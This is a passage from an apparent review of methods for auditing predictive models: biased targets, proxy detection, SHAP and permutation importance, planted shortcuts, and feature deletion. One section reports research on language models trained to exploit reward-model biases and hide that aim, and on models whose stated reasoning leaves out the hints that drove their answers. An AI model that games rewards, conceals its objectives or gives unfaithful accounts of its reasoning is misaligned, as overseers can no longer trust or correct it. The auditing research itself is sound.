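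Coston treats a failed check as inconclusive and advises collecting more data first. If the model keeps failing, the team should reconsider the target and whether the task suits prediction, rather than adjust the model until it passes.

Later work by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also qualifies the playbook's advice to focus on the target and not the features. They showed that leaving out certain features can reduce the harm from a biased target when no better target is available. The playbook may still be right that a model with a biased target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include".

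### What the checks can't settle

The second measure may share the target's bias. Suppose doctors in the invented hospital diagnose every condition in group A but only three out of four in group B. Patients with a score of $6,000 then have three recorded conditions in both groups, so the comparison shows no gap, even though those in group B actually have four. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the playbook. Even blood pressure data can be biased, because readings are recorded only for patients who come in.

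Some intended outcomes are never recorded, such as how a rejected applicant would have done in a job. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explores a partial solution, which is to use experts' decisions as the target where the experts consistently agree and the recorded outcome elsewhere. This works poorly if the experts share a prejudice.

People may also disagree about the goal. Universities use software called Navigate to predict which students will drop out, but the target can be enrolment until the next autumn, graduation within four years or graduation at any time. A student who takes a year off to work and then finishes would count as a failure under the first two targets and a success under the third. Data can show who gains and loses under each definition, but the university still has to choose one. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the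 Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) adds that some decisions have several goals, so a single target may not be enough.

### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues examined eight systems that predict people's futures in order to make decisions about them. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each, including a mismatch between target and goal. For example, the lender Upstart used repayment or future salary to stand in for creditworthiness. They consider such systems illegitimate by default and think developers should have to justify them satisfactorily before anyone uses them.

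The main defence of using an imperfect target is that the alternatives are also flawed. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and fixed rules can be crude. Many studies have found that statistical rules outperform experts at many prediction tasks. An imperfect target can also be useful. The cost-based algorithm in the health audit found patients who were much sicker than average.

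Studies that compare models with people usually judge both by the recorded target. This favours the model, because it was trained to predict that target, while a doctor or loan officer may have been pursuing a broader goal. A fairer test would compare the model with current practice on a measure closer to the intended outcome.

A target's validity is hard to prove before building anything, because retraining on alternative targets means building several models. A team can still write down the intended outcome before it starts, and compare people with equal scores before anyone acts on those scores. Teams should require more evidence when the stakes are higher. The data scientist who estimated reading ability from an early lesson accepted a rough measure because the company used it only to evaluate changes to its lessons, and would have set a stricter standard for university admissions.

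## Finding proxy features inside a model

Comparing people with equal scores can show that a model underestimates one group's needs, but not which part of the model is responsible. A lender that finds such a gap has to look inside the model to work out whether zip code, spelling or a combination of harmless-looking columns is acting as a proxy for race.

### Association and influence

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-developed method, a two-part test. The method breaks a model into its intermediate computations, such as one branch of a decision tree. The model shows proxy use if the result of one of these computations is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output.

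Their main example comes from the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant. In a simplified version, each customer buys one of four equally popular products. Pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, and everyone else buys alcohol or camping gear.

A test that flagged every model whose inputs can predict a protected attribute would flag nearly every model, because almost any protected attribute becomes predictable with enough inputs. For example, one retailer sends baby advertisements to customers who buy vitamins or lotion, which amounts to using pregnancy. Another uses the same purchase data but sends the advertisements to customers who buy vitamins or alcohol, a rule that selects pregnant and non-pregnant customers equally often. The test would flag both retailers because their data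 can predict pregnancy.

Comparing outputs has the opposite weakness. Suppose half the customers in each group look at advertisements. A third retailer sends baby advertisements to pregnant customers who look at them and to non-pregnant customers who don't. Half of each group gets the advertisements, so the outputs show no gap between the groups, even though only pregnant customers see the advertisements.

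To separate these cases, Datta and colleagues measure the association between a computation *X* and the protected attribute *Z* as

association = 1 − [H(*X* given *Z*) + H(*Z* given *X*)] / H(*X*, *Z*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 0 if *X* and *Z* are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes when the analyst replaces a person's result for that computation with a random person's. The three retailers compare as follows.

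| Who gets baby advertisements | Computation tested | Association | Influence | Gap in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of vitamins or lotion | Bought vitamins or lotion | 1 | 0.5 | 100 points |
| Buyers of vitamins or alcohol | Bought vitamins or alcohol | 0 | 0.5 | None |
| The masked rule | Bought vitamins or lotion | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The formula counts prediction in both directions so that the test singles out the part of the purchase record that matches pregnancy. The full record predicts pregnancy perfectly, but pregnancy doesn't predict which of two products a customer bought, so the full record has an association of only 0.5.

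An auditor has to see how the model computes its output, because Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements. Suppose the protected attribute is whether two coin flips landed differently. A program that checks whether this attribute disagrees with the first coin uses the attribute, but its output always matches the second coin. A program that just reads the second coin therefore gives identical outputs, even though that coin by itself reveals nothing about the attribute. The drawback of looking at the code is that two programs with the same behaviour can get different results on the test.

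### Detection, repair and judgement

The detection algorithm reports each expression in a model whose association and influence exceed chosen thresholds. Datta and colleagues tried it on a decision tree that predicted high incomes from census data on about 48,000 people. They had left out marital status, which they treated as protected, but the tree used a "relationship" column that was nearly equivalent to it. After they deleted that column and retrained, the tree contained a weaker proxy built from age, sex and capital losses. Deleting all three columns might have made the tree much less accurate.

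Their repair algorithm instead replaces part of the offending expression with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least, and leaves most of the tree unchanged. To test both algorithms, the researchers inserted a proxy for alcohol use at random places in a tree that predicted students' grades. The detection algorithm found the proxy every time, as the theory guarantees. After repair, the share of unchanged predictions fell in proportion to the proxy's influence, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions.

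Someone still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. Another model of students' grades used short study time, a proxy for alcohol use, but the researchers considered this appropriate because study time plainly matters for grades. They were more worried by a model for advertising contraceptives in Indonesia, in which low education was a proxy for religion. The law may also decide the question. In the companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues note that American law doesn't treat voluntary characteristics such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they correlate strongly with race. People must also choose the thresholds, and a lower threshold gives them more cases to judge.

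The method also requires the company's cooperation, because an auditor must have the model's code, representative data and each person's protected attribute. Many companies don't collect that attribute. The search can miss a proxy that is spread over many weak terms, and a large neural network written out as a program would be far too long to search.

### Proxies made of several features

Regression models pose a milder version of the problem of spread-out proxies. Their terms can go in any order, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a way to search the combinations together. For a model

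*Ŷ* = β₁*X*₁ + … + βₙ*X*ₙ

they define a component as any sum that takes between none and all of each term:

*P* = α₁β₁*X*₁ + … + αₙβₙ*X*ₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Association is the squared correlation between *P* and the protected attribute *Z*. Influence is the component's variance divided by the prediction's variance, Var(*P*)/Var(*Ŷ*).

A small example shows why combinations matter. Let *Z* and a harmless quantity *W* be independent, each with variance 1. Suppose the model sums two features, *Z* + *W* and 0.6*Z* − 0.7*W*.

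| Component | Squared correlation with *Z* | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| First feature, *Z* + *W* | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second feature, 0.6*Z* − 0.7*W* | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Both features, 1.6*Z* + 0.3*W* | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 70% of the first and all of the second, 1.3*Z* | 1.00 | 0.64 |

No feature has a squared correlation with *Z* above 0.6, so an analyst using that cutoff would drop nothing, but the prediction is almost a copy of *Z* because the two features' *W* parts largely cancel out. The last row is an exact copy, which a search that could only include or exclude whole features would miss. Checking the features against each other wouldn't help either, since their correlation is only about −0.08.

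Yeom and colleagues search for components by treating each term as an arrow whose length is the term's standard deviation. The angle between two arrows reflects their correlation. Components associated strongly enough with *Z* lie inside a cone around *Z* or its opposite, and the most influential one is the longest arrow in the cone. Finding it is a non-convex problem, so a solver can stop at a component that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

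The researchers therefore maximise a simpler quantity, the sum of each α times the standard deviation of its term. This sum is never smaller than the component's own standard deviation, and it makes the problem convex, so a solver can reliably find the maximum. If the maximum is below the threshold, the model contains no proxy. If it is above, the model may contain one, and the analyst can calculate the true influence of the component the solver found.

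### Two law enforcement datasets

Yeom and colleagues first examined the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The researchers didn't have the model that produced the scores, so they fitted a regression to the scores of 290,085 people using the same eight inputs. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in scores.

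Proxies for race were weak. Among components with a squared correlation with race of at least 0.02, the largest influence was 0.23. When the threshold was raised to 0.05, the largest influence was below 0.01. The method also lets an auditor exempt one input whose use in the model is justified. With gang membership exempt, no remaining proxy had a squared correlation of 0.033 or more.

The researchers consider this consistent with the model not discriminating. That seems too generous, since the 20% of variation that their regression did not explain could include proxy use that a linear model can't represent. The exemption also assumes that the gang records are sound. If police were quicker to record gang membership for Black residents, exempting gang membership would hide that bias.

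The second dataset covered 1,994 American communities. The researchers trained a regression to predict violent crime from 90 social and economic inputs, after removing those that measured race directly. The protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. A component made from 58 inputs had a squared correlation of 0.85 with this attribute and an influence of 0.34, while no single input had a squared correlation above 0.73. Another component had an influence of 14.5. It varied far more than the prediction did, since other terms cancelled out most of its variation. Exempting any one input made little difference because others could take its place.

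The model's predictions had a squared correlation of 0.65 with racial composition, compared with 0.48 for actual crime rates. This difference doesn't establish Yeom and colleagues' claim that the model amplifies the bias. Predictions leave out the random variation in crime, which raises their correlation with anything the inputs capture well. A regression that explained 74% of the variation could produce the same rise without widening the gap between communities.

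### Permutation importance and SHAP

Most analysts use more general tools, which score each feature's importance. One of the oldest is permutation importance, in which the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error rises.

Shuffling a feature's column breaks its link to the other columns. If the data include both sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling either one creates pregnant men. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains that the importance score then depends on what the model predicts for cases unlike any in its training data. In the paper's simulation, five features had equal effects on the outcome, and two of them had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. Linear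 regression ranked the features correctly because the true relationship was linear, which made its predictions for the unfamiliar cases sound.

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature correlated with a useful one can keep a false importance score even with unlimited test data.

Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives such as removing the feature and retraining, which avoids impossible cases but can hide a proxy. In a linear model, the resulting score is the feature's squared weight multiplied by the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. *Feature Importance* (2023) points out that a feature perfectly correlated with another therefore scores zero. A lender with two columns that both identify the neighbourhood could remove either one without losing accuracy, and might conclude that neighbourhood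 doesn't matter.

SHAP, another popular tool, divides a single prediction among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The analyst adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected prediction when it is added. It is hard to decide what to assume about features that haven't been added yet. The "interventional" version draws their values without regard to the known features, while the "conditional" version draws values that typically occur with the known ones.

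Interventional and conditional Shapley values can give different answers about whether a model uses a feature. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs *X*₁ and ignores *X*₂. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and a person scores 2 on each. The interventional version assigns the whole prediction of 2 to *X*₁. The conditional version assigns 1.1 to *X*₁ and 0.9 to *X*₂, because knowing *X*₂ helps predict the model's output.

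An engineer who wants to know what the code reads needs the first answer. A regulator who suspects that a model is tracking race without reading it may prefer the second, although that answer would also flag a model that merely reads something correlated with race. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that some specialists recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while others reject it for risk management because it relies on unrealistic combinations of features.

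In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe further problems with both versions. Under the conditional version, the result depends on which columns the analyst lists. If a model adds two independent features, *A* and *B*, and the analyst also lists an exact copy of *B*, then *B*'s share of the prediction halves, though the model behaves the same way. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree. Under the interventional version, a company can hide discrimination from an audit. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial cases that a common SHAP method creates.

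Even without these faults, the tools would measure something different from the two-part test, namely how each feature affects accuracy or the output. In the example with *Z* and *W*, they would show that both features matter but not that together they reproduce *Z*.

### Comparing coefficients

Another approach is to add the protected attribute to a regression and treat any weight the other features lose as a proxy effect, as the FTC did with insurance scores.

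Pope and Sydnor (2011) build a remedy on this idea in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The analyst estimates the weights with the protected attribute included, then replaces each person's value for that attribute with the average when making predictions. This can eliminate proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than banning the contentious features. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require companies to use models like this, which isolate the predictive power of the features that aren't suspect.

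The comparison becomes unreliable for the strongest proxies. If a feature has a correlation of 0.95 with the protected attribute, the standard error of its weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated, so the data provide little evidence about how to divide the weight between them. In the example with *Z* and *W*, the two features determine *Z* exactly, so adding *Z* as a third input would leave no unique set of weights to compare.

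Noise can also make a legitimate feature look like a proxy. In Khani and Liang's example of two groups with equally noisy signals, the weight on the signal fell by almost half when group membership entered the model. The signal measured quality directly and lost weight only because it was noisy, but an auditor might mistake the drop for a proxy effect. The auditor would need to know how reliable the signal is before treating the drop as a reason to restrict the signal.

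### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can check explanations of image models against a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They classed a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

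The researchers tested four methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. They compared each highlighted image with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. For the hand X-rays, the methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the faulty model, but they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the normal model, which didn't rely on the tag. For dogs, the ranges overlapped almost completely, at 0.71 to 0.88 on the faulty model and 0.73 to 0.81 on the normal one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

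Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4. It was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when the researchers both warned people about possible shortcuts and gave them a method that tests a named concept, such as "hospital tag". An analyst who can already name the shortcut could add it to some images and see whether the predictions change.

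*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to compare explanation methods and argued that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

A newer experiment gives a reason for the false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. The first set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The second had it on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal, and the third had no watermarks. When the watermark no longer predicted the animal, the AUC of models trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which shows that they had relied on it.

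Five popular methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was visible, whichever set the model had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative in training. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, gave similar results. With some methods, reversing the number code for light and dark pixels made the watermark seem less important than its surroundings, though the pictures were the same.

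These results cast doubt on a well-known success of such methods. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a model recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which an explanation method had highlighted. The model may well have used the watermark, but Clark and colleagues show that the method would probably have highlighted it even if it hadn't. They did find a small but statistically clear increase in importance when the watermark had been informative. But an auditor with only one model has nothing to compare it with, so such a small difference is of little practical use.

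More recent designs vary the strength of the shortcut or use other methods to explain the model. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each class's training images, then checks whether the importance of real concepts falls as the model depends more on the block. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations, which alter an image until the prediction changes. If the altered image has a stronger watermark instead of a smile, the model may be relying on the watermark. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to regions of particular training images and report that this exposes planted patches that ordinary highlighting misses.

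### Hidden objectives and stated reasons

Researchers can plant an objective, as well as a shortcut, in a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

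Three teams found the objective. They combined unusual prompts, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal numbers into features that people can often label. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is encouraging for a developer's own auditors, but most outsiders have the same limited access as the fourth team. The training data also contained documents describing the biases, so the exercise doesn't show that internal features alone would have been enough.

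Reading a model's reasoning is easier but less dependable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Both models are now old, but the same problem appeared in the 2026 loan experiment in which Gemma favoured fluent English and almost never mentioned it.

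Changing a model's internal features gives better evidence than reading its explanations because it tests whether a feature influences decisions, which Datta and colleagues require in addition to association. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in several models' internal numbers that represented race and gender, and removed them while the models assessed job applicants. The gaps between groups shrank to less than 2.5 percentage points. Removing a feature that merely accompanied the decisions would not have had this effect. The method requires the auditor to know which attribute to look for and to have access to the model's internals.

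### What removing a feature can cost

Auditors who find a proxy or shortcut may want to delete it. Khani and Liang used celebrity photographs to test the effect of doing so. Their networks predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the full model also received a column recording whether the person wore earrings. They trained on only 1,000 labelled photographs because, in their theory, a shortage of data makes deletion risky.

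| People in the photographs | Share of data | Accuracy with the earrings column | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

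Deleting the column lowered overall accuracy by one point, but the changes within groups were much larger. Accuracy rose by almost 26 points for people who wore only earrings and fell by 11 for those who wore both. Deletion helps the people for whom the shortcut gave the wrong answer, so whether it is fair depends on who they are and how much an error harms them.

A second experiment, on detecting toxic comments, shows how serious the losses can be. The researchers removed words for identities, such as "gay" and "Chinese", so that a model couldn't use them as signs of abuse. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40. Part of that loss may reflect bad labels, since the human raters had marked some comments as toxic merely for saying that a user was gay. But other comments are toxic only because of the identity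 they mention, and a model can't detect them without the word.

Deleting one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. In a small example with two shortcuts, Khani and Liang show that removing one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. In the photographs, a model that used both hair colour and earrings correctly classified 37.0% of the people who wore only earrings. Without hair colour, that fell to 33.3%. Balancing the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label doesn't guarantee a solution. Khani and Liang prove that deletion can still help or hurt, depending on the other features. In an experiment with handwritten digits, more training data narrowed the difference between models with and without the shortcut.

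The last column of the table shows the paper's remedy, self-training. The full model first labelled 50,000 unlabelled photographs. A new model without the earrings column then learned from those labels and the original 1,000. It recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people who wore only earrings.

Self-training is a good way to remove a shortcut that might be missing or misleading in future data, but a poor way to prevent proxy discrimination. In the linear case, Khani and Liang prove that the new model gives every person the same prediction as the full model, because it learns to reconstruct the deleted feature from the others. A lender could use this method to remove zip code from its model's inputs and still give every applicant the same score as before. Checking the input columns would not reveal this, so an auditor would have to search the new model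 for combinations of features that reproduce zip code.
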